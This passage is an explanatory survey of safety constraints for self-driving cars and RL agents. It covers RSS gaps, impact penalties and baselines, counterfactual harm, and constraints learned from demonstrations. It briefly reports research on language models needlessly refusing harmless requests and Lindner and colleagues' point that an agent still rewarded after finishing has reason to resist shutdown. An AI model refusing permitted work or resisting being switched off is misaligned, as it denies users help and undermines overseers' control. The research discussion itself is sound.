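If the result is negative, the distance is zero. The rear car's speed is v_r, the front car's speed is v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during the response time, and must then brake at b_own or harder. It expects the front car to brake no harder than b_lead. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

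Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b_own is 4 m/s² and b_lead is 8 m/s². Then:

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres

If the rear car had to allow for the leader stopping instantly, the last term would disappear and the distance would be 68.2 metres. With cars five metres long, a lane could carry about 1,500 cars an hour at the spacing that includes the last term and about 980 at the spacing without it. Unlike a fixed distance margin, the required gap also shrinks in slow traffic, to 6.6 metres when both cars travel at 5 metres per second.

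RSS also covers cases where the gap is already too small, for example because another car has cut in. After its response time, the rear car must brake by at least b_own until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It therefore always has a permitted action, which a flat ban on short gaps would not guarantee. The rule for following other vehicles also avoids contradictory requirements, because each vehicle ahead sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration and the car obeys the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if a car also had to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

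This rule provably prevents a car from running into the car ahead, as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_lead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this with a computer-checked proof and also proves that the rule is optimal.

The proof assumes that the leader can stop no faster than its brakes allow, but a leader that hits a stationary lorry may stop far more quickly. A car following at 43.2 metres that accelerated during its response time and then braked at only 4 m/s² would hit the wreck at about 14 metres per second. If it held its speed and braked at 8 m/s², it would stop after 35 metres, short of the wreck. It has this margin only because the formula assumed gentle braking. If a manufacturer set b_own to 8 m/s², the required gap would fall to 14.3 metres, and even a car that braked that hard would hit the wreck at about 18 metres per second.

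Measurement errors also change the safe distance a car calculates. If it overestimated the speed of the vehicle ahead by 10%, it would calculate 37.9 metres instead of 43.2. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing errors in a separate part of their proposal.

The RSS paper acknowledges that its settings trade safety against usefulness. A very high b_lead covers more possible situations, but makes the car so defensive that traffic can't flow normally. The paper says regulators should choose the values, which could differ between robotic and human drivers and between dry and icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. It also objects that RSS doesn't state its rules in formal logic, so nobody can work out what they imply. The later computer-checked proof answers this objection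 only for movement along a lane.

### Learning within a set of acceptable actions

RSS fixes in advance what the car may assume about other road users. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the designer choose an acceptable level of risk. The simulated car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, where it might meet a pedestrian, another car or both. It could brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate.

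Before training, a program calculated, for each situation and action, the highest possible probability of completing the turn without a collision. An action was acceptable if this probability was above 0.9999. The car then learned by trial and error, trying only acceptable actions. If no action was acceptable, it took the safest one.

The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 simulations. The table gives the average number of simulation steps to complete the turn, followed by the percentage of runs with a collision.

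| Policy | Pedestrian | Car | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of acceptable actions | 77; 0% | 76; 0% | 87; 0% |
| Learned choice of acceptable actions | 17; 0% | 22; 0% | 28; 0% |
| Learned with a collision penalty | 23; 0.63% | 15; 0.20% | 22; 0.96% |
| Hand-written rules | 42; 0.05% | 27; 2.18% | 42; 3.62% |

After learning, the restricted car was three to four and a half times as fast as one that chose acceptable actions at random. When it had only a pedestrian to avoid, it was also faster than the car that had learned from penalties.

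The same experiment shows that a car can fail to find a useful policy even when one exists. When Bouton and colleagues raised the collision penalty to five times the reward for finishing, the penalised car stayed at its starting position, although the restricted car had shown that it was possible to cross without collisions. Heavy penalties early in training can lead a car to avoid driving altogether, and this car never learned to do otherwise.

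The guarantee is weaker than 0.9999 suggests, because it applies to each action separately and assumes that the car drives as safely as possible afterwards. A car that used the whole allowance at each of 28 steps could have a total collision risk of about 0.28%. The actual risk was probably much lower, since 10,000 simulations without a collision make a rate above about three in 10,000 unlikely.

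The method also depends on a good model of the other road users, and Bouton and colleagues assumed that the self-driving car knew everyone's intended route. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of road users. Considering the other car and the pedestrian together would have involved about 23 million combinations of states, so the researchers solved a separate problem for each and allowed only actions that were acceptable in both. If there were none, the self-driving car braked hard, which was always safe at this junction.

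A car can also get stuck because nobody has given it a useful action to choose. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro that picks from a list of suggested manoeuvres. If at least one is safe enough, the system chooses among the safe ones to make progress. Otherwise, a recovery policy minimises the risk. When all the suggestions came from a model that imitated human drivers, the car got stuck in 54.5% of a set of difficult simulated scenes. Adding manoeuvres from a hand-designed planner reduced this to 17.0%, but collision violations rose from 82.2% to 87.6%. These rates are so high partly because the other road users followed recorded paths and couldn't react to the car. The comparison still suggests that some of the gain in movement came from driving less safely.

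### Language models that refuse harmless requests

Designers have used the same kind of constraint to train chatbots. Dai, Pan and colleagues (*Safe RLHF*, 2023) trained one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. They then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score within a limit, using a multiplier to adjust the balance between the two. A chatbot that refuses to answer is like a car that stays parked, because a refusal is rarely harmful or helpful.

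*FalseReject* (2025) tested 29 language models on harmless requests that looked dangerous and found that needless refusals were still common. Extra training on such requests substantially reduced these refusals without making the models less safe overall. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that the safety rules allowed, such as a general explanation without dangerous details, whereas earlier models had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that this made the model more helpful and its remaining safety failures less severe.

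## Counting only the harm the car causes

A cost of 1 per collision treats the following three cars alike. The first hits a pedestrian at 10 metres per second when it had plenty of time to stop. The second is waiting at a red light when another driver runs into the back of it. The third, like the car in the earlier example, is too close to a wall to stop, but braking would cut its impact speed from 20 metres per second to about 9.

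Exempting every crash that the car couldn't avoid would spare the car at the red light a penalty. But it would also remove the penalty for hitting the wall, whatever the speed, so the third car would have no reason to brake. If its reward deducts points for harsh braking, it would earn more reward by hitting the wall at full speed.

The alternative is to count only the damage from each crash beyond what the car would have caused if it had braked as hard as possible once the danger appeared. The table measures damage as half the square of the impact speed, the car's kinetic energy per kilogram.

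| Crash | Cost of 1 per collision | Unavoidable crashes exempt | Damage beyond full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian it could have stopped for | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Another driver hits it at a red light | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brakes, then hits the wall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hits the wall without braking | 1 | 0 | 160 |

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety resolves such cases by determining which driver broke a rule. Comparing what happened with an alternative course of events, or baseline, requires no such rules, but someone has to choose the baseline, and a bad choice can excuse almost any harm.

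### Penalties for changing the world

Much of the work on baselines concerns agents whose designers have not listed the harms to avoid. An impact penalty lowers the agent's reward according to how far it has changed its surroundings. Lindner and colleagues write the general form as:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ × d(s, b)

Here R_spec is the reward the designer wrote, s is the actual state, b is the baseline state, d is the deviation between the two, and λ sets how heavily the deviation counts.

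In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) prefer a penalty to a constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes. A cooking robot that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs for an omelette, whatever the reward. If irreversible changes instead carry a penalty of the right size, the robot will break the eggs but walk around a vase.

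Relative reachability is a measure of deviation from a baseline state. The reachability of a state is γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and replacing a torn-off wing mirror takes 100 steps, the reachability of the state with the mirror intact falls from 1 to about 0.37. Relative reachability averages such losses over all possible states and ignores gains. Ten torn mirrors make more states harder to reach than one, so the penalty grows with the damage. A simpler measure, which considers only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, reaches its maximum after one irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

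Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of other goals the agent might have had. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals, compared with taking no action:

penalty = λ × average of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no action) |

Q_i is the total reward the agent could still earn under goal i. Gains in Q_i count as well as losses. Q_i matters because, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains, designers can correct a faulty reward later, but the correction is futile if the agent has already made the right goal unattainable. Randomly generated goals were enough to make agents in small test worlds cautious but still effective.

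*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die on a grid. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain cells, and destroying green patterns on the way did not affect its reward. In the most changeable of four tasks, an agent with just one extra goal, which a program had derived from random exploration, earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of the side effects. In another task, the method removed only a quarter of the side effects. At a high enough λ, the agent stopped moving entirely.

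### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues show its flaw in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't restore the starting state. An agent that loses reward for this has a reason to take the dish away first, although its task is only to cross the room.

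Another baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent can leave it alone. Suppose instead that the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent does best to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. A taxi with this baseline might collect the fare for taking a patient to hospital and then drive the patient home.

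To prevent this, the designer can reset the baseline at every step to what would have happened without the agent's latest action. Once the vase is safe, the new baseline is a safe vase. However, checking only one step ahead can miss delayed effects, since a vase dropped from a tower is still intact one step later. The program therefore has to simulate the future with and without the action and compare the results.

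| Baseline | What the agent may do wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | Stop other people from changing things |
| No action from the start | Undo the good its task has done |
| No action at the latest step | Leave its own delayed damage unrepaired |

### Opening a door and leaving it open

The last fault in the table led Krakovna to change her mind. In 2018, she and her colleagues favoured restarting the comparison at every step, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommended measuring from the start instead.

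In one example, an agent has to go to the shop. It opens the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the step-by-step baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts the breakage. Closing the door behind it doesn't reduce that penalty, and once the agent is outside, the baseline of doing nothing already includes the open door and the broken vase. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the vase survives, so the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door.

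A car can get into the same position by edging out of a side road and stopping across the lane. With the step-by-step baseline, the blocked lane soon counts as normal, so the car has no incentive to clear it before somebody arrives.

But if we measure from the start, the agent again returns the vase to the belt. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said the reward function could prevent this by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact. She acknowledged that this makes more work for the designer, and agreed that it is hard to specify all the good consequences of something like a cancer cure.

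Lindner and colleagues also object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may be large enough to make it ignore side effects. They add that some tasks have no clear finishing point, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. They distinguish between undoing a step on the way to the goal, such as closing a door the agent had opened, and undoing the goal itself. They conclude that no existing baseline allows the first without also allowing the second.

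### Doing nothing on a motorway

All of this assumes that doing nothing is harmless. That is usually true for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Suppose it would hit a barrier at 30 metres per second, causing damage of 450 on the scale used above. If only damage beyond that baseline counts, the car can hit another vehicle at 25 metres per second, causing damage of about 310, without penalty. The step-by-step baseline has this fault throughout the journey, and the baseline from the start has it if the software takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

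Lindner and colleagues therefore want the baseline to be a safe policy, which they say is hard to design for tasks that need continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, want the baseline to represent whatever happens by default, safe or not, because the agent doesn't cause those outcomes. That works for the sushi but not for a car that is already in control, because part of the car's job is to prevent the crash that would happen if it stopped steering. "Doing nothing" is also ambiguous for a car. It could mean releasing the pedals, holding the current speed or never leaving the garage. Krakovna said on AXRP that the idea is not well defined in the real world.

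Even with a safe baseline, an impact penalty is poor at separating harm from the effects of ordinary driving. A car that pulls out one second later may change who gets through the next traffic light, and so change the positions of dozens of vehicles ten minutes later. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, ordinary driving causes 50 units of deviation, and a collision adds 5 more. The car will set off only if the penalty weight λ is below 0.2, which makes the added penalty for a collision less than 1 point. If risky driving would gain the car 2 points but certainly cause a collision, λ would have to exceed 0.4 to deter it. But at 0.4, the penalty for an ordinary trip is 20 points, so the car stays parked.

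Lindner and colleagues describe this as a choice between an agent that does nothing and one that is insufficiently regulated. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because a car that foresees more consequences of pulling out incurs a larger penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) shows how to adjust λ while the agent is operating, with statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. In the example above, though, no value of λ both lets the car drive and deters the collision, so the designer would have to change what counts as deviation.

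Schimpf and Fluri add in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that these methods assume the agent can observe the whole state of the world. The simulations also become less accurate the further ahead they run, especially a problem for a baseline that starts at the beginning of the journey. They support these points with argument rather than experiments, but the first assumption doesn't hold for a car in traffic, which can't see round corners or know where other drivers are going.

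Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about what people care about. A car's designers already know that people want to avoid collisions, so they can use the baseline just to decide how much of a collision to attribute to the car.

### Comparing the learned policy with braking

Vaskov and colleagues take this approach. They keep an ordinary cost for collisions and give the program a default policy, which in their tests is to brake as hard as possible. The constraint limits how much worse the learned policy can do than the default.

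The simplest version compares averages. Let V_learned be the worst violation of the safety limit on a trip under the learned policy, and V_default the worst under the default policy, with later violations counting for less. The constraint is:

E[ V_learned ] ≤ E[ max(0, V_default) ]

The default policy always meets this limit, so the constraint is feasible even when some crashes are unavoidable. But it lets the car offset a crash it causes by avoiding another. Suppose braking ends in a crash from five out of 100 starting positions, and all crashes are equally bad. A car that learns to avoid three of those crashes can cause three new ones from the other 95 positions, where braking would have been safe, and still meet the limit. Vaskov and colleagues note that looking only at the worst few per cent of trips doesn't solve this, because the car can trade crashes within that group as well.

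The next version of the constraint makes the comparison from every state the car reaches, rather than once for all starting positions. It still averages over chance outcomes. Suppose the road ahead is equally likely to be dry or icy, and the car can't tell which. If it brakes, it stops in time on a dry road and does 10 units of damage on ice. If it swerves, it does 10 units of damage on a dry road and none on ice. Both average 5 units, so the constraint permits swerving, even though on a dry road it causes a crash that braking would have prevented.

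Their final version compares the two policies under the same chance events. It adapts a definition from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), which illustrates the idea with two medical treatments. Half of all patients die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have lived without it. Its harm is therefore 10%, and the harm of Treatment 1 is zero.

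For the car, Vaskov and colleagues define the harm at a state s as:

harm(s) = E[ max(0, V_learned − max(0, V_default)) ]

Both violations are now measured from s onwards, and V_default is the violation that would have occurred if the default policy had taken over at s on the same road with the same disturbances. The outer maximum prevents a lucky escape on ice from cancelling a crash on a dry road. In the example, the swerve causes 10 units of harm on a dry road and none on an icy one, for an average of 5.

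The inner maximum lets the car use spare room without this counting as harm. Violations can be negative, so a car with three metres to spare scores −3. If braking would leave three metres and the learned policy leaves one, the car has come closer but hasn't violated the constraint, so the harm is zero.

The constraint takes the greatest harm at any point on the trip, discounted for how late it comes, and requires the average over trips to be zero:

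E[ max over t of γ^t × harm(s_t) ] = 0

The default policy causes no harm relative to itself, so at least one policy always satisfies the constraint. Unavoidable crashes therefore no longer make the multiplier grow without bound.

The formula also handles the open door. If the agent opens the door and closes it again, the harm measured from inside the house is zero. If it leaves the door open, the formula still counts the harm measured from inside the house, even though the broken vase is the default outcome once the agent is outside.

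### The rover and the tractor-trailer

In the first of two simulated tests, a rover had to drive around a U-shaped corridor and stop at a goal. The surface's grip varied from run to run, and the rover received noisy readings of its position and the grip. Its default policy was to brake fully while steering towards the middle of the corridor. From half of the starting positions, even this policy would have led to a violation.

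The other test was to park a tractor-trailer. The trailer's wheelbase varied, and the software couldn't observe it. The default was to brake fully and hold the steering steady, which failed from 22% of the starting positions. The penalty for a collision rose with the square of the speed, so slowing down before an unavoidable impact reduced the penalty.

After each stretch of driving, the program reran the simulator from every state the vehicle had visited, with the default policy controlling the vehicle and the same disturbances. Each rerun lasted five steps (2.5 seconds) for the rover and four steps for the truck, and the program used a learned estimate for anything later. This added 5% to the rover's training time and 25% to the truck's.

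Vaskov and colleagues tested each policy from 20,000 starting positions. In the table, harm is the share of runs in which the vehicle did worse than the default policy would have. Success is the share in which it reached the goal safely, counting only starts from which the default was safe. Most constraints have two versions, one limiting the size of violations or harm and the other limiting their probability.

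| Constraint | Rover: harm | Rover: success | Truck: harm | Truck: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Behavior Specification (earlier method) | 6% | 95% | 18% | 90% |
| Instantaneous Constrained RL (earlier method) | 9% | 93% | 20% | 89% |
| No comparison, size | 10% | 92% | 18% | 90% |
| No comparison, probability | 5% | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Average over all starts, size | 6% | 96% | 23% | 79% |
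| Average over all starts, probability | 4% | 97% | 19% | 92% |
| Average at each state, size | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| Average at each state, probability | 3% | 89% | 18% | 92% |
| Counterfactual harm, size | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
| Counterfactual harm, probability | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |

A counterfactual harm constraint had the lowest rate of harm in both tests. For the rover the rate was 2%, compared with 4% to 10% for the six methods that made no comparison or compared only on average over all starts. For the truck it was 11%, compared with 16% to 23%. The constraint didn't lower either vehicle's success rate.

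However, a different version worked best in each test. Limiting the probability of harm worked best for the rover, but did slightly worse for the truck than a constraint with no comparison. Limiting the size of harm worked best for the truck and was unremarkable for the rover. A designer who had to choose one version in advance would have seen a clear benefit in only one test. Vaskov and colleagues suggest that the truck could achieve zero harm in an unavoidable crash only by braking at exactly the maximum, which a policy that chooses its actions partly at random seldom does.

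The comparison with the first four rows is also uneven, because those vehicles trained only from easier starts, at a standstill. The vehicles with the average comparison are a fairer test, because they trained from the same mixture of starts as those with the harm constraint. One of them satisfied its own constraint but had the worst result in the table, with harm in 23% of the truck's runs, as the argument about trading crashes predicts.

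Vaskov and colleagues worked with one vehicle at a time, a hand-designed default policy, and a simulator that could replay the same disturbances. Disturbances on a real road can't be replayed. If the default policy is poor, the measure also leaves out harm that the car could have avoided. For example, a car that brakes and hits the wall at 9 metres per second has done no harm by this measure, even if it could have steered into an empty lane beside the wall. The reward may still teach the car to steer, and the trained vehicles did avoid some crashes that their default policies would have had.

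### Crashes that other drivers cause

Other drivers create a problem that fixed obstacles don't. Suppose the car is crossing a junction on a green light when another driver runs the red light and hits it. If the car had braked to a halt ten seconds earlier, it would not have been in the junction, so the formula counts the crash as harm the car caused when measured from that earlier moment. The discount reduces the amount but doesn't remove it. The formula could even count a crash in which the car is hit from behind at a red light, because the car might have escaped if it had stopped further back.

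In the rover's corridor, a skilled enough driver can reduce harm to zero. In traffic, a limit of zero could rule out driving, because a car that had stopped earlier would have avoided most crashes. The designer would have to allow some harm, add a rule about blame, or start the comparison only when a danger appears, as in the table of the three cars.

The comparison also depends on how other people would have reacted. If the car had braked, the driver behind might have braked too or run into it. Krakovna described a similar problem on AXRP. If there is a 10% chance that a customer will come in and eat the sushi, the agent should leave it for the customer if one is coming, and shouldn't destroy it if nobody is. She wanted to compare with one specific alternative rather than an average of several. She suggested reusing the simulator's random numbers, but called this unsatisfying because it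 is unclear how it would carry over to the real world. Vaskov and colleagues do something close to what she suggested.

### Default action or default utility

Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about whether harm should depend on a default action. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) instead use a default utility, a level of well-being that a person is entitled to expect. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes them to be worse off than another action would have.

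The main example is a driverless car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway. The car will hit the vehicle in eight seconds, but its passenger, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. We can assign this outcome a utility of 0.5, hitting the vehicle a utility of 0, and escaping unhurt a utility of 1.

If the default action is to do nothing, the definition used by Richens and colleagues gives zero harm, because Bob would have been hurt more badly if the car had done nothing. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at 1 and conclude that the car did harm him. Their test for causation can hold some actual facts fixed, including the fact that the car never hit the stationary vehicle. With that fact fixed, Bob would have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence.

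They add that the car did not strictly harm Bob, since the real alternative was worse, and that the manufacturer could use this to justify the decision. Bob replies that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as one of the options, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that the two sides disagree about which actions were available.

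Beckers, Chockler and Halpern return to the two treatments in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). They take a cure as the default utility and compare every option with every other. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, so its harm is 20%. Treatment 1 fails 20% of patients, and Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, so its harm is 16%. They object that if the default is to treat nobody, as Richens and colleagues assume, a doctor who treats nobody counts as harming nobody, and that a default action can never count as harmful, even when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of a rare reaction.

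Richens and colleagues reply that the default is a point of comparison, not a recommendation. The standard treatment can be compared with no treatment to judge whether it harmed a patient, and a failure to treat can be compared with the standard treatment to judge whether the doctor did harm. This is a good answer for a court, which can choose the comparison after the event, but it helps much less in training, where the designer has to choose one default in advance. If that default is hard braking, a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag on a motorway and causes a pile-up is counted as having done no harm.

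Richens and colleagues also give a counterexample to the rival definition. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier if the officer had attempted a rescue. The soldier would have died either way, but the officer counts as harming him under the rival definition, because it allows the fact that the second sharpshooter didn't fire to be held fixed. Richens and colleagues argue that the officer failed to help the soldier but didn't harm him.

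The practical objection may matter more for a car. The definition based on a default utility requires searching through every available action and many combinations of fixed facts. Beckers and colleagues expect the models used for questions of harm to be small, but a car's steering and braking can vary continuously, so a program can't list all the options. Vaskov and colleagues chose a default action partly because a default utility would have to be worked out from the car's situation and movement. They add that a setting with several agents or policies might need elements of the default-utility definition.

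A default utility doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable either. *Quantifying Harm* describes a driverless car that has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. A fast trip has a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9, and a death −1,000,000. Expected utility is then about 0 at the limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, so maximising it favours the lower speed, as does minimising expected harm. Yet in the example most people want a car that drives at the limit. Beckers and colleagues can match that preference by treating the tiny probability as zero. This describes how people choose, but it would be a poor rule for a manufacturer with a million cars on the road. If each car made one trip a day, the manufacturer would expect about one death a day at the limit and one every two days at the lower speed.

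### Estimating harm without a simulator

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) estimates harm from recorded data instead of replaying events. Its method estimates the probability that each action will leave an individual worse off than a reference action would, then subtracts a multiple of that probability from the reward. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on the adjusted rewards. The paper's examples come from medicine and education, and it applies the method to an HIV dataset, but it names autonomous systems as another possible use.

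The obstacle is that nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same individual. Data can show that an action is better on average, but not how often the same person would have done worse with it. The researchers therefore have to assume a correlation, ρ, between the two outcomes. With normally distributed outcomes, the probability of harm is:

Φ( (r′ − r) ÷ √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

Here r and σ are the average and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, r′ and σ′ are the same for the reference action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the chosen action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2, the probability of harm is 36% when ρ, the correlation between the two outcomes, is 0 and 13% when it is 0.9. No amount of data of this kind can show which value of ρ is correct, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

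The method also treats individuals as independent of one another. That may be reasonable for patients with separate treatments, but two cars that meet at a junction share an outcome.

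## Learning constraints that the designer did not write

Comparing a car with a default policy can show how much the car is to blame for a collision, but only if somebody has listed collisions as a cost. In the puddle example from the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the designers had carefully tested the car for safety but hadn't accounted for soaking pedestrians. If the cost function counts only collisions, soaking a pedestrian adds no cost, whatever the budget or baseline. An impact penalty doesn't require a list of harms, but it also penalises harmless changes.

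Besides the difficulty of foreseeing side effects, the survey gives two reasons for such gaps. The machine may be used in places unlike those where its designers tested it, and people differ in what they will tolerate. For example, the makers of a robot vacuum cleaner learned only after people in Asia began using it that it could catch the hair of someone lying on the floor.

### Adding rules one at a time

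Adding a rule each time somebody reports a new side effect can leave most side effects without a rule. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of side effect that nobody has listed, and each happens on one trip in a million. Together they affect about one trip in 1,000. A test programme of 100,000 trips has a 9.5% chance of revealing any particular one, so it would reveal about 95. After the designers add 95 rules, an unlisted side effect still happens on about one trip in 1,100. About 90 of the 95 would have turned up only once, which would suggest to the testers that many more remain.

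New rules can also cause problems, like the one that left the Boston cars stuck behind seagulls. Some researchers therefore try to infer constraints from how people drive, or from how people judge the car's driving.

### Inferring limits from safe drivers

Suppose a program watches several safe drivers without knowing their goals. One is turning left, another is turning right and a third is in a hurry. If they all avoid something despite their different goals, they probably share a constraint. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method called CoCoRL.

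CoCoRL describes each way of driving by its averages on a few features. Suppose driver A spends 16% of the time over the speed limit and 4% too close to another car, and driver B spends 4% and 16%. If both are safe, a car that drives like A on half its trips and like B on the other half averages 10% on each feature, and it must be safe too. This holds as long as each hidden limit applies to a weighted sum of the features. If A's sum and B's sum are both within the limit, so is any average of the two. CoCoRL permits every policy π whose averages f(π) are a mixture of the demonstrators' averages:

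f(π) = λ₁ × f(driver 1) + … + λ_k × f(driver k)

The weights λ are zero or more and add up to 1. An ordinary constrained learning algorithm then looks for the best permitted policy for a new goal. The weights mix the averages, not the steering. If one driver passes a cyclist on the left and another on the right, a car that steered halfway between them would hit the cyclist.

A more common approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations. This can go wrong even with perfect data. A fine of 33.3 per collision would explain why the taxi drove recklessly in one hour out of ten, but under that fine, driving recklessly all the time would be just as good. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems every reward inferred this way has the same fault. They also show that there may be no single penalty that explains the behavior of two drivers with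 different goals, even if the program is given both goals.

They tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way intersection, with hidden limits on four features.

| Feature | Limit, as a share of time steps |
|---|---|
| Over the speed limit | 20% |
| Too close to another car | 20% |
| Colliding | 5% |
| Off the road | 10% |

These limits are far too loose for a real road, so "safe" in the results means only that the car stayed within them. The demonstrators were simulated drivers with different destinations and preferences about speed and heading, each optimised to do well within the limits.

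There were three tests. In the first, the car had the same kinds of task as the demonstrators. In the second, it had to go straight after learning from drivers who turned left or right. In the third, it learned in traffic where the other drivers were defensive and kept large gaps, then drove among aggressive ones who kept small gaps. Every policy that CoCoRL found in its permitted set was within the hidden limits. With about 200 demonstrations, its policies also earned high rewards.

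The cars trained with inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored the limits on speed and distance, especially when the goal changed. A program that copied the demonstrators perfectly did better than CoCoRL on familiar tasks. But it couldn't go straight when the demonstrations contained only turns, and it broke the limits in aggressive traffic.

CoCoRL's designers helped it a good deal by giving it exactly the four features that the hidden limits used and by leaving out the destination. If they had included the destination, going straight would have been outside the permitted set, because no demonstrator in that test went straight. CoCoRL therefore learned how much of each listed hazard was acceptable, but it could not have learned that splashing people was a hazard.

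### When the demonstrators are too careful

The test with aggressive traffic changed the other cars but not the demonstrators, so it doesn't show what a car learns from unusually cautious drivers, but the mathematics does. Suppose 200 driving instructors never come within a metre of another vehicle. Every mixture of their behaviour also spends no time that close, so the over-constrained car can't pass the delivery van in the narrow street, even if the true limit would have let the instructors pass.

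Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can permit more than this and still guarantee safety, because the true limit could be exactly where the demonstrators stopped. They also prove that, with enough demonstrations, the car performs as well as the best safe policy. But that proof requires varied demonstrators who are at least roughly optimal for their own goals, so some of them must drive right up to the limits.

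When the permitted set was small, the search also sometimes failed to find any policy inside it, and the car then defaulted to standing still before the intersection.

Careless demonstrators cause the opposite error. If one driver speeds 40% of the time, the permitted set expands to include that behaviour, and a car rewarded for speed will drive more like that driver. CoCoRL cannot prevent this because it assumes that every demonstration is safe.

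### Asking people to label the car's own drives

Good demonstrations can be hard to get, but people can judge what a car does. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator sees a drive split into segments and says whether each segment was safe. A segment counts as unsafe if it contains one unsafe moment. The program uses these answers to learn a cost of 0 or 1 for each situation, and trains the car with a multiplier. To save effort, the evaluator is shown only those drives that contain enough unfamiliar situations.

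The researchers tested this on three simulated driving tasks. The hidden cost covered leaving the road, driving backwards, speeding and getting too close to other vehicles. Each drive lasted up to 100 time steps, and the program needed a label for every step.

| Task | Drives shown | Labels, at 100 a drive |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past a blocked road | 6,242 | 624,000 |
| Changing lanes | 3,511 | 351,000 |
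| Overtaking with oncoming traffic | 2,912 | 291,000 |

At one label a second, the first task would take a person about 173 hours. The researchers instead used a script with access to the true cost, so the labels were always correct. Over six training runs per task, the cars were about as safe as cars trained with the true cost. They committed far fewer violations than cars trained on reward alone, even though that reward included a penalty of 100 for a collision.

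Labelling whole drives would take much less work, but an untrained car drives so badly that the evaluator would mark every drive unsafe. Long segments also cause errors later in training, because each moment gets the label of its whole segment. The program treats a situation as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Suppose the car joins a motorway on 100 drives and later speeds on 60 of them. With one label per drive, joining the motorway appears in 60 unsafe drives and 40 safe ones, so the program learns that doing so is unsafe.

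Speeding appears only in unsafe drives, so the program identifies it correctly. Chirra and colleagues prove that if the labels are correct and cover every situation, the learned cost can be too high but never too low. So a car that stays within budget under the learned cost also stays within budget under the true cost.

The false alarms can still leave the car over-constrained, and they can be hard to correct because a car that has stopped joining motorways produces no new drives to show that joining is harmless. The researchers suggest this is one reason their policies became too cautious when the program kept only recent labels.

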